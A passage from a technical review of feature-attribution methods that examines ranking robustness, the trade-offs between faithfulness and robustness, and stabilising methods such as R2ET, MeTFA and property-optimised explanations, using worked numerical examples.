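Chen and colleagues also counted how many steps the ranking attack needed on each input before a top-k feature first fell below one outside the top k. For R2ET on COMPAS, the number of steps had a correlation of 0.89 with thickness and 0.06 with the Hessian norm. They conclude that thickness measures ranking robustness and that curvature, which earlier defences targeted, hardly does.

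The 0.89 figure is based on thickness measured along the path to attacked inputs. An appendix reports results for nearby inputs generated with random Gaussian noise instead. The figures are for R2ET, and on the last three datasets the attack had to reduce P@k below 0.8.

| Data | Thickness, attacked inputs | Thickness, random inputs | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
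| COMPAS | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The correlation is probably high partly because both measures being compared use an attack. The reported thickness values, between 0.91 and 1, support this suspicion. They cannot be plain average gaps, because the ordinary MNIST network has a thickness of 0.97 but its largest gradient entries are only about 0.01. They look more like the proportion of the line on which the order holds, which is the original definition. If an attack flips a pair late, the order holds for most of the line towards the attacked input, so a high correlation is almost automatic.

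Thickness from random inputs avoids this circularity. It is still a better guide than curvature on four of the five datasets, but it is a weak guide outside Adult. The weak correlation for curvature is less of a problem than it seems, because the certificate divides the gap by a measure of curvature. In the bank model with softplus, curvature varies a thousandfold while the distance to the tie stays the same.

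Thickness helps to explain R2ET's failures. On Bank, the full version had a thickness of 0.934, below the ordinary network's 0.969, so training on the lower bound had reduced thickness instead of raising it. The variant without the curvature term reached 1.000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R2ET does not always perform best because it optimises a substitute for thickness. They advise dropping the curvature term for data with few features and keeping it for data with many.

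They also offer a theorem to support wide gaps. It gives an upper bound on the number of steps that a particular attack algorithm needs, and this bound rises with the range of values that the gaps can take. But an adversary who needs at most a million steps may still succeed in ten, so raising the bound doesn't make the attack harder.

### Whether the stable explanations are faithful

A network could keep its top features in place and still give a misleading explanation. Chen and colleagues apply three removal tests of faithfulness to the trained networks in an appendix. Each cell gives the ordinary network's result, followed by R2ET's.

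| Data | Fraction removed before the decision flips (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Bank | 0.23, 0.11 | 0.14, 0.24 | 0.04, 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 0.17, 0.27 | 0.37, 0.39 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| MNIST | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| ADHD | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.28, 0.26 |
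| BP | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.29, 0.29 |

R2ET improves comprehensiveness on all six datasets. It improves the fraction removed on three datasets and worsens it on the other three. Sufficiency gets worse on the three tabular datasets and improves only on ADHD.

Each pair of numbers compares two networks as well as two explanations. Comprehensiveness rises when a network responds more strongly to its top features, and R2ET rewards networks for doing that. The improvement may therefore come from a change in the network rather than a more accurate explanation of it. Under the simplest definition of faithfulness, equality with the gradient, the two explanations are equally faithful because both are gradients. The results give no sign that R2ET's stability comes with a general loss of faithfulness, but they are too mixed to show a gain.

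### Guarantees since 2025

Later work has looked for guarantees that remain useful on large networks. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the difficulty in a related problem, attributing a prediction to training examples instead of input features. It calculates an interval that must contain each example's influence if the training data shift by a limited amount. The order of two examples is certified only if their intervals do not overlap. With ordinary Euclidean distances, the method could not certify any pair on ResNet-18 features. These features vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, which inflated the worst-case rate of change about 10,000-fold. The radius for input features also divides a gap by a worst-case rate of change, so a similar imbalance could make it too small to be useful.

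Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure stability as a probability instead of guaranteeing it in the worst case. An attribution is stable if the features it selects lead to the same prediction when the model also sees some of the others, and "soft" stability is the probability that this holds. This does not certify that the features keep their ranking. Earlier methods could certify an explanation only after heavily smoothing the classifier, which reduced its accuracy, and their guarantees were often too conservative. The new algorithm estimates stability from samples and works with any model and any attribution method. Jin and colleagues find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. However, a probability over random additions protects less well than a worst-case guarantee against an adversary,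 who would choose the most harmful additions.

*RoSHAP* (2026) stabilises the ranking against a different source of change, the sample of data. It repeats the analysis on many bootstrap samples (random redraws from the original data) and treats each feature's Shapley value as a distribution instead of a single number. Features rank highly if their scores are consistently non-zero, large and steady across the repetitions. For one set of image explanations, this took 50 runs of a vision transformer, though approximating the distributions with normal curves can reduce the computation. The resulting ranking helps to separate real signals from features that scored highly by chance in one sample. The method does not limit what an adversary can do by altering a single input.

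## When a faithful explanation ought to change

### Two rectangles of equal area

A robust explanation changes little when the input changes little. But if the model responds differently to changes in its features at the two inputs, an explanation that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, the earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ gives the area of a rectangle with sides x₁ and x₂. Rectangles of 1.0 by 1.1 and 1.1 by 1.0 both have an area of 1.1, but the gradient is (1.1, 1.0) for the first and (1.0, 1.1) for the second. Lengthening the shorter side adds more area, and the shorter side is x₁ in the first rectangle and x₂ in the second.

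An explanation that always ranked x₁ first would therefore give the wrong gradient for the second rectangle. If ties are allowed, the closest such explanation is (1.05, 1.05), which differs from the true gradient by 0.071, about 5 per cent of the gradient's length.

Multiplying each gradient entry by its input removes the conflict, because the scores are then (1.1, 1.1) for both rectangles. Unlike the gradient, each score measures how much area would vanish if that side shrank to zero, which is all of it. For this function the two scores are equal at every input, so no change to the rectangle can reverse their order, and the explanation is both correct and stable.

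Even for the plain gradient, the reversal depends on the units. If we record x₁ in half-metres and x₂ in metres, the gradients become (0.55, 1.0) and (0.50, 1.1), and x₂ ranks first for both rectangles. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes this dependence, because a smaller unit makes the input value larger and the gradient smaller by the same factor.

Whether faithfulness and robustness conflict therefore depends on what a faithful explanation has to get right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness, including completeness. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values are complete because the two sides' scores of 0.55 add up to the area of 1.1, whereas gradient times input is not, because its scores add up to 2.2. The choice of definition partly determines which explanation researchers judge more faithful, as *Navigating Disagreement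 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

### Explanations as the solution to an optimisation problem

Tadesse and colleagues make such choices explicit. Most attribution methods follow a fixed recipe, and researchers check the properties of the result afterwards. Property-optimised explanations reverse this order. The user states how much each property matters, and an algorithm searches for the scores that satisfy the mixture best. With p and q standing for inputs and i and j for features, the four losses are

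faithfulness loss = sum over p of ‖e(p) − ∇f(p)‖²,

robustness loss = sum over pairs p, q of s(p, q) ‖e(p) − e(q)‖²,

smoothness loss = sum over p and pairs i, j of t(i, j) (eᵢ(p) − eⱼ(p))²,

complexity loss = sum over p of ‖e(p)‖₁.

The weight s(p, q) is large for similar inputs, and t(i, j) is large for similar features, such as neighbouring pixels. The algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the four losses.

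Tadesse and colleagues say that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. They give no proof, but the claim follows from the faithfulness and robustness losses. If the faithfulness loss is zero, every explanation equals the gradient at its input. If the robustness loss is also zero and all the weights s(p, q) are positive, the gradients must all be the same. But a linear model is not sufficient. The gradient of 2x₁ + x₂ is (2, 1) everywhere, which is faithful and robust but not smooth if the two features count as similar. The complexity loss is zero only if every score is zero, so all four losses can be zero only for a model whose output never changes.

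They also use a second definition of faithfulness, which replaces the first loss with the sum of (e(p) · p − f(p))². Under this definition, the scores (0.524, 0.524) reproduce the area of 1.1 for both rectangles. The same explanation therefore has no loss for faithfulness, robustness or smoothness, even though the area is not a linear function. The definition is lenient because it sets one equation for two unknown scores. The conflict returns if the explanation must also have low complexity. The scores with the smallest l1 norm that reproduce the area are (0, 1) for the first rectangle and (1, 0) for the second, so the simplest explanations disagree completely.

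### The price of robustness at two points

The following calculation applies the gradient version of these losses to the two rectangles. It is an illustration and not a result from Tadesse and colleagues. Let p be (1.0, 1.1), let q be (1.1, 1.0), and choose the two explanations that minimise

‖e(p) − ∇f(p)‖² + ‖e(q) − ∇f(q)‖² + λ ‖e(p) − e(q)‖².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

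e(p) − ∇f(p) + λ (e(p) − e(q)) = 0,

e(q) − ∇f(q) − λ (e(p) − e(q)) = 0.

Adding them shows that the average of the two explanations stays at the average of the two gradients, (1.05, 1.05). Subtracting the second from the first gives

e(p) − e(q) = (∇f(p) − ∇f(q)) / (1 + 2λ).

The penalty therefore shrinks the difference between the explanations by the factor 1/(1 + 2λ). (Tadesse and colleagues count each pair of inputs twice, once in each order, which turns 2λ into 4λ.)

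| λ | Explanation at p | Explanation at q | Gap between the scores | Distance between the explanations | Error at each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1.075, 1.025) | (1.025, 1.075) | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| 4.5 | (1.055, 1.045) | (1.045, 1.055) | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| 49.5 | (1.0505, 1.0495) | (1.0495, 1.0505) | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.070 |

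The last pair of explanations is 100 times as robust as the first by the distance measure, but no more robust by ranking, because the order reverses and P@1 is zero in every row. The two scores become equal only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

The two explanations never agree on the order in this example because the gaps at p and q are equal and opposite. If the first rectangle is instead 1.0 by 1.3, the gap at p is 0.3, while the gap at q is still −0.1. Any λ above 0.5 then makes both explanations put x₁ first, because the penalty pulls them together and the gap at p is wider. This order is stable but wrong for q, where x₂ has the larger effect.

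Fixing the order directly would introduce less error. If both explanations must score x₁ at least as high as x₂, the best choice is (1.1, 1.0) at p and (1.05, 1.05) at q. The squared errors add up to 0.005, half the total from making the two explanations identical.

The calculation also shows that the explanation at p depends on the gradient at q. Tadesse and colleagues note that optimising the robustness of one explanation means assigning explanations to many other inputs. If a lender explained a batch of refusals together, the scores in one applicant's letter would depend on who else was in the batch.

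### Smoothing is not a dial

Adding more noise can make SmoothGrad less faithful without making it more robust, although people often assume that it trades faithfulness for robustness. Tadesse and colleagues found this for a sum of cubes when they tested functions with three inputs on a grid of values from −5 to 5. On a sum of exponentials, more noise could make the explanations both less faithful and less robust.

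A short calculation accounts for both results. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation δ.

| Term in the model | Gradient entry | Average over the noise | Faithfulness to the gradient | Differences between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Falls | Unchanged |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ · e^(δ²/2) | Falls | Grow |
| sin x | cos x | cos x · e^(−δ²/2) | Falls | Shrink |
| x₁x₂ | x₂ (for x₁) | x₂ | Unchanged | Unchanged |

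Only the sine behaves as the dial metaphor suggests. For the cube, smoothing adds the same constant to the score at every input, so the differences between explanations remain. For the rectangles, smoothing has no effect because the noise averages out.

The optimised explanations covered the whole range of best trade-offs for most of the functions, and the competing methods did not. This is partly because Tadesse and colleagues scored every method on losses that only their own method and two others were designed to minimise. In these experiments they also gave all pairs of inputs the same weight, however far apart, so they measured how similar the explanations were across the whole grid, not how stable they were under small changes. In a later experiment on photographs, they weighted pairs by similarity and could adjust faithfulness, robustness and smoothness separately.

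### Is the explanation unstable, or the model?

Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of a model, which is how quickly its output changes with the input, from the sensitivity of an explanation. A faithful explanation of a quickly changing model may have to change quickly too. They add that a strict limit on how fast explanations may change also applies to small input changes that alter the prediction. They advise maximising robustness only among explanations that are faithful enough.

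An explanation can also change faster than the output. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) jumps where x₁ = x₂, while the output changes continuously. An ordinary robustness test does not show whether the instability comes from the explanation method or from the model.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to take the model's part out of the measurement. They object that most tests treat two inputs as similar because they look alike or have similar numbers, when the model may treat them very differently. Under their definition, x′ is similar to x only if

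|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the logit of the predicted class, the raw score that the network later turns into a probability. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average l2 distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of inputs similar to it. A lower value is better.

Random noise is a poor source of such inputs. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85 per cent. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 images in 1,000 kept the right class. This is a problem for tests that do not check the class, but not for the standard attack on explanations, which discards images whose class has changed.

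To find better neighbours, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network for each image. One part generates pictures, and another learns to tell them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Extra terms in the training objective control the class and the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They then compared a well-trained network with one that had seen the training data only once or twice. The two networks' accuracies were 99 and 69 per cent on handwritten digits, 84 and 57 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 95 and 77 per cent on chest X-rays. Under an older sensitivity measure, the ranking of attribution methods depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came last for the good network and fourth for the poor one, and on the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. Under the new measure, the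 ranking was the same for both networks on every dataset.

Kiourti and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that their measure captures the method and not the model, but any fixed ranking of the methods, even an arbitrary one, would be just as consistent. The size of the scores could also keep the order constant, because a method whose scores are always small will show small l2 distances on any network.

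The output condition is also loose in practice. Their example images allow the logit to differ by up to 5. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, which reduces a confidence of 99.9 per cent to 87 per cent. As printed, the training term for the logit is positive until the logit has fallen by δ, and zero from then on. This pushes the generated images towards the edge of the permitted range, although the definition only requires them to stay inside it.

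Even an exact version of the definition would not resolve the case of the rectangles. Their outputs are identical and they lie 0.141 apart, so they count as similar for any δ and any ρ of at least 0.141. The measure would then penalize the gradient for changing by 0.141, although the gradient is correct at both inputs. Subhash and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Agarwal and colleagues (2022), which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation, or in its logits if the internals are not available. Dividing by the change in output makes the problem worse for the rectangles, because that change is zero. Dividing by the change in internal representation may work better, because two inputs with the same output can activate different units. A definition of similarity could also require equal gradients, but gradient explanations would then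 pass every test by definition.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using the correlation between predicted and actual drops in output. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less robust but more faithful methods, while SmoothGrad was the second most robust and the least faithful. The researchers ask whether this reveals a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Part of the pattern may arise because the test removes features entirely, and integrated gradients and gradient times input account for a feature's distance from the baseline, while SmoothGrad does not.

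### Sensitivity as evidence of faithfulness

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reverse the usual robustness test. They cite Ju and colleagues' finding that attributions may change because the model's reasoning has changed, which makes a changed attribution poor evidence against the method. They therefore look for pairs of similar texts that the model classifies differently, and a method fails if its explanation hardly changes between them. They present passing this test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

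They produced the pairs with three attacks on the classifier, which replaced words with near-synonyms, misspelled words, or changed details such as names and places. For each pair they compared the two rankings of words with

adversarial sensitivity = (1 − τ) / 2,

where τ is a version of Kendall's correlation that can handle lists with different words. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. The table gives the results for BERT, an early transformer, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that are either positive or negative.

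| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity, words | Sensitivity, misspellings | Sensitivity, names and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
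| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Across the three datasets and both models tested, the gradient scored between 0.04 and 0.34, while LIME and SHAP scored between 0.52 and 0.86. The methods rank differently on removal tests. On SST-2, the gradient beats gradient times input on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency but does much worse on sensitivity. The last column is based on few pairs, because changing names and places rarely altered BERT's answer.

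The scores are hard to interpret as measures of faithfulness. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about zero and so a sensitivity of about 0.5. A method that assigned random scores would therefore beat the gradient and roughly match integrated gradients. A sensitivity above 0.5 means that the second ranking tends to reverse the first, and in a two-class problem this can happen without any change in how the model works. The probabilities of the two classes sum to 1, so the gradient for "negative" is the gradient for "positive" with every sign changed. If the method explains whichever class the model predicts, the signed ranking reverses when the prediction flips.

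Two details in the results fit this reading. Apart from the gradient, the methods generally scored lower on AG News, a dataset of news articles with more than two classes, where a new class doesn't simply reverse the signs. Several of the highest scores also came from changes to a single name or place, which leave nearly the whole text unchanged. The plain gradient may have scored low because text tools often report only the size of each gradient, which has no sign to reverse. In that case, the low score would reflect what the method displays and would be little evidence of whether it is faithful to the model.

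The condition isn't strictly necessary either. A linear classifier's output can cross the threshold between two classes while every weight stays the same, so an explanation that reports those weights is completely faithful but doesn't change. Manna and Sett assume that a different output must come from different reasoning, but here both outputs come from the same reasoning.

The idea is still somewhat useful as a warning. Huang and colleagues found misclassified images whose heat maps closely matched the originals, and a user would want to know which methods allow this. Adversarial sensitivity also doesn't contradict robustness, because robustness tests usually compare similar inputs with the same prediction, while adversarial sensitivity compares similar inputs with different predictions. One method can therefore do well on both. Neither test identifies the right explanation when the prediction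 stays the same but the reasons for it change, as with the two rectangles.

### When robustness and faithfulness rise together

Some instability comes from the method itself. LIME, for example, draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same image can give different maps. Reducing that randomness makes the explanation more stable without hiding anything about the model.

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), a procedure that works with any attribution method. It makes noisy copies of the input, explains each one, and sorts the scores that each feature receives. It then calculates a confidence interval for the median score and averages only the scores inside it. With ten copies and a 95 per cent interval, seven of the ten scores remain. Because MeTFA drops the extreme scores, a single unusual explanation has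 little influence on the result, whereas SmoothGrad averages all the scores.

For RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, MeTFA reduced the average standard deviation of the scores under noise from 0.116 to about 0.05. It barely helped ScoreCAM, which does no random sampling and was already stable. MeTFA's effect on faithfulness depends on the measure. The figures below, for 1,000 photographs, show a score that rises when a few highlighted pixels are enough to restore the prediction and when removing them destroys it. The robust version averages this score over noisy copies of the photograph.

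| Method | Standard, original | Standard, with MeTFA | Robust, original | Robust, with MeTFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| RISE | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| IGOS | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

IGOS, which finds the important region by optimisation, improved on both measures, but the other two methods scored slightly worse on the standard one. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original explanations had overfitted to fragile details of the image. The large gains are on a measure they designed, which tests explanations on noisy copies much like those that MeTFA averages over. The clearest evidence comes from text data, a set of toxic comments on which MeTFA made LEMNA, an explanation method for recurrent networks, more stable and improved its scores on all three standard removal tests.

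Gan and colleagues also report that MeTFA weakens attacks on explanations, even when the attacker knows about it. For one method, the manipulated map ended up at an average distance of 0.17 from the attacker's target, compared with 0.09 without the defence. Being further from the target does not show that the defended map was close to the true one. Gan and colleagues accept that MeTFA cannot fix a method with a fundamental fault, such as one that gives every feature the same score, though such a method would be perfectly stable.

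Smoothing can improve faithfulness even for a method with no randomness, provided that faithfulness concerns changes of some size. Under the bank's max(x₁, x₂) model, the applicant at (1, 0.99) has a gradient of (1, 0), and her neighbour at (0.99, 1) has the reverse. A smoothed explanation could give both of them (0.5, 0.5). Suppose someone raises or lowers one of her signs at a time and compares the predicted change in the score with the real one:

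| Size of each change | Mean squared error of (1, 0) | Mean squared error of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.00000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0041 | 0.0021 |

The gradient is exact for tiny changes, but for changes of 0.1 the smoothed explanation has about half the error. The smoothed explanation is also the same for both applicants. Subhash and colleagues cite a similar result from Yeh and colleagues, that averaging explanations over a neighbourhood can make them both more stable and more faithful. Smoothing cannot make the explanation more faithful in the rectangle example, because lengthening one side by any amount adds that amount times the other side to the area. The gradient is therefore already exact for a change of any size to one side.

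### Changing the model instead

If the instability comes from the model, a developer can train a different one. Subhash and colleagues report a proof by Tan and Tian (2023) that robust models produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones. Training with R2ET or a high learning rate also stabilizes explanations by changing the model, without making them less faithful under the gradient definition.

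Under other definitions, retraining may or may not help. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training that constrains a model's attributions, for example so that they stay on the object in a photograph. The constraint can make explanations look more plausible, but whether high-scoring features then have more effect on the output depends strongly on the network's architecture and the explanation method.

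*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and includes a condition on the model in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a given set of interventions within some tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the inputs that those interventions produce. If the interventions mask words, the training data must have included masked text. This addresses the problem that removal tests create unfamiliar inputs. It also means that no explanation based on masking can count as faithful for a model trained without masked text, however accurately the explanation predicts the effects.

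All of this is of limited use to someone who wanted the original model explained. Suppose a developer replaces the area function with the linear model

g(x₁, x₂) = 1.05x₁ + 1.05x₂ − 1.105.

Like the area function, g gives 1.1 for both rectangles, but its gradient is (1.05, 1.05) everywhere. The explanation is now faithful and perfectly robust. An unlimited robustness penalty produces the same scores for the original function, but there they are wrong at both inputs. The two models also differ elsewhere. For a 2 by 2 square, the area is 4 and g gives about 3.1.

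A developer who has not yet chosen a model can reasonably treat stable explanations as one reason to prefer a model, and weigh them against any loss of accuracy, because people will need explanations of whichever model makes the decisions. But an applicant is entitled to know why the old model refused her, and explanations of a retrained model may not tell her, because it may rely on other factors or even accept her. An auditor looking for a fault in the old model can't rely on the retrained one either, because retraining may have removed the fault along with the unstable explanations.

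## Whether ranking robustness belongs to interpretability or to adversarial resistance

Researchers usually justify ranking robustness by readers' needs but test it against attacks. In the abstract of *Robust Ranking Explanations*, for example, Chen and colleagues write that most people can interpret only the top few features, so it is critical to make those features robust to adversarial attacks. Whether ranking robustness counts as interpretability or as adversarial resistance matters because helping readers and stopping attackers require different tests and fixes.

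### The argument from the reader

The argument for treating ranking robustness as part of interpretability assumes that people read only a short ordered list of features, and that this list cannot teach them how a model works if it changes between inputs they cannot tell apart. If so, a stable order is part of what makes an explanation interpretable.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue more generally that giving similar inputs similar explanations is a key desideratum for interpretability, but they compare scores, not ranks. Chen and colleagues make the case for ranks, arguing that the top features and how stable their positions are matter most to how people perceive an explanation. They designed thickness to measure that stability.

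The first premise has little direct evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that they have demonstrated ranking to be "more consistent with human intuition". In the 2023 version, they support this with pairs of heat maps for which distance and overlap disagree, but their experiments compute scores from models and do not involve any readers.

Top-k thickness also fits the premise badly because it ignores the order within the top k. If people do use that order, the measure leaves out part of what they use. Rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list, would suit the premise better.

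Chen and colleagues support the second premise with the example of a small photograph of a ship. Four networks classified it correctly, all relying on the front of the hull. After the ranking attack, the explanations of two networks also included the wheelhouse, while those of the two trained with R2ET stayed on the same regions. Chen and colleagues concede that the wheelhouse may be one reason for the classification, but say the inconsistency causes confusion and mistrust.

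This kind of confusion arises only when someone sees both maps. A person who sees only the attacked map finds a ship with its hull and wheelhouse marked, which is as easy to read as the original. Similarly, the explanation given to the applicant with warning signs of 1 and 0.99 would name the other sign if the two numbers were swapped, but her letter is still just as easy to read. A single unstable explanation can therefore be fully interpretable in the narrow sense.

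The premise is more convincing when one person receives several explanations. Suppose a refusal letter gives education as the third reason. The applicant enrols in a course, corrects a small error in the savings she declared, and applies again before the course has ended. The second letter gives debt as the third reason and doesn't mention education. Both letters were easy to read, and she can see how the two forms differ, but she no longer knows what to work on. The instability harms her because she used one explanation to plan for another input. This agrees with the finding that robust explanations help people with what-if questions, and makes stability useful for interpretability in the wide sense.

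However, the premise cannot hold strictly for rankings. The rectangle of 1.0 by 1.1 metres can be turned into one of 1.1 by 1.0 in ten steps, each lengthening one side by a centimetre and shortening the other by the same amount. Hardly anyone could see a single step. If the order of the two sides had to stay the same across every step that people cannot see, it would have to be the same for the first and last rectangles, even though a different side is now longer. The same reasoning applies to any inputs connected by a chain of invisible steps, so the strict requirement allows only one ranking for all of them. Scores avoid this problem because they can change slightly at each step, while an order can only change abruptly. A usable requirement would have to permit some changes of order, for example where two scores are nearly tied.

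The strict requirement in effect allows only a constant explanation. A bank that printed "income, savings, education" on every letter would have a P@3 of 100 per cent under any noise and any attack, but its letters would give no information about the model. Ranking robustness is therefore not enough for interpretability in the wide sense. It could still be part of interpretability, as brevity is, since these letters are also brief and brevity isn't enough either.

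Chen and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that a model that robustly uses irrelevant features is not useful in practice, and inspect heat maps to see whether R2ET produces such models. On handwritten digits, the 50 pixels ranked highest for the R2ET networks followed recognisable parts of the digit, while those for the ordinary network did not. But this inspection measures plausibility. An edge detector would also follow the digit, and small changes to the image would hardly affect it.

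### The argument from the attacker

Chen and colleagues open with an argument about readers, but most of their work on ranking robustness is security research. They use the usual threat model, in which an adversary perturbs the input without changing the predicted class. They defend R2ET as equivalent to training against such an adversary, though their proof falls short of showing this. Their main results are P@k scores under attack, which by definition measure a form of adversarial resistance.

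The definition of thickness is less one-sided, because Chen and colleagues allow the nearby inputs to come from random noise as well as from an attack. Their lower bound holds for both. They took the term "ranking robustness" from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where it was already used for both kinds of change. Zhou and Croft (2006) examined how noise affects the order of search results, and Goren and colleagues (2018) examined manipulated documents.

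In search, the adversary has an obvious motive, because the owner of a page wants it to rank higher. Chen and colleagues note that attacks on search usually move one candidate or distort the results of one query, whereas their own attack tries to swap any important feature with any unimportant one. It is harder to see who would want that. A loan applicant gains nothing by altering her form if the bank still rejects her and only the reasons change. Someone who wanted to discredit a hospital's software might accept any change to its heat maps, but most people with a motive would want a particular feature to appear or disappear. The attack is therefore better understood as a stress test than as a model of a likely adversary.

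Ordinary noise makes it harder to classify ranking robustness as adversarial resistance. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise displaced most of the top pixels, so rankings can fail without anyone trying to distort them. Adversarial resistance does protect against such noise, since an explanation that survives the worst change within a size limit also survives every random change within it. But Huang and colleagues found networks whose explanations almost never failed under random changes and nearly always failed under an attack. A hospital concerned only with scanner noise could reasonably accept such a network, although it has hardly any adversarial resistance.

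The classification also has trouble with an attack that changes the scores but not their order. Suppose the bank's five scores are 0.90 for income, 0.60 for savings, 0.50 for education, 0.40 for debt and 0.10 for age, and an adversary lowers income to 0.52 and savings to 0.51. P@k is still 100 per cent for every k, and both rank correlations are still 1. But the bar chart, which showed income as the main reason, now shows three reasons of almost equal weight. The l2 distance between the two explanations is 0.39, more than four times the distance for the small change that replaced education with debt in the top three.

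An attack can do more harm when the ranking uses the size of the scores and ignores their signs. Changing the debt score from −0.4 to +0.4 would lead the applicant to believe that her debt had helped her, without changing the ranking. Ranking robustness is therefore only part of adversarial resistance, and it is the relevant part only when the reader sees a list without signs or sizes.

### Stability as evidence about something else

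Ranking robustness might also matter mainly as a sign of faithfulness. There is a precedent in search, where the title of Zhou and Croft's paper presents ranking robustness as a framework for predicting how well a query will perform, so the stability of the results was of interest as a sign of their quality.

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) classifies robustness in a similar way. It lists a lack of robustness among five "plausibility flaws" that affect almost all explanation methods. The other four are explanations that do not depend on the model's parameters, tests that use unnatural inputs, sensitivity to the choice of baseline, and the lack of a known correct answer. Despite their name, these flaws are reasons to doubt that an explanation is true to the model, or that anyone can check whether it is. They do not concern how convincing the explanation looks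 to a person.

A stable ranking is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations of the model are stable more often than unfaithful ones, and whether they are depends on the model. They may be for a nearly linear model, because its gradients hardly change and any instability in an explanation must come from something else. For the bank model max(x₁, x₂), the exact gradient changes abruptly at the corner where x₁ = x₂, while a constant list does not change, so stability near the corner is evidence against an explanation. Telling which case applies requires already knowing a good deal about how the model behaves.

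Another view is that ranking robustness describes the model's smoothness. This fits gradient explanations well, because a fixed model has a fixed gradient and the explainer can do nothing to make the ranking more stable. R2ET therefore changes the network, not the explanation method. But the ranking's stability also depends on the gap between the features' importance scores. The view fits sampling methods such as LIME less well, because two runs on the same input and model can rank the features differently.

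### A philosophical account of robust explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat robustness as a condition for trusting an explanation. Philosophers of science use the term for a check on whether a result comes from the world or from quirks of one experiment or model. If several methods with different sources of error reach the same result, it is less likely to be an accident of any one of them. Schuster and Boge apply this check to explanations of neural networks because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with.

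One of their two criteria, explanation method robustness, concerns a single method. Let z₁ and z₂ be two inputs, each together with the model's output for it, and let X(z) be the explanation of z. With d′ as a distance between cases and d as a distance between explanations, the criterion requires that

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ,

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′.

The first criterion requires a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. The second, explanatory robustness, requires different methods with the same goal to agree when they explain the same case, and not to agree when each explains a different case. The context determines how distance is measured and how much difference is tolerated. A method's agreement with other methods matters only if the method meets the first criterion.

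The second condition excludes the constant explanation, which would score well if ranking robustness were the only criterion. Schuster and Boge accept that different cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, so they offer a weaker version that requires only that distinct cases be unlikely to receive the same explanation. The constant explanation fails this version too, because it is the same for every case.

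Schuster and Boge use the criterion to sort published criticisms of saliency maps. Maps that look alike for trained and randomised networks break the second condition when it is applied to models instead of inputs. Rudin describes a case that also breaks the second condition, in which two very different predictions have nearly identical maps. In another study, adding the same constant to all the inputs left the predictions unchanged but altered several kinds of map. Schuster and Boge count this as a breach of the first condition, provided that the measure of distance between inputs ignores such a shift. They also cite a comparison in which no method fully met the first condition, though gradient-based methods came closer than those that use only the model's outputs.

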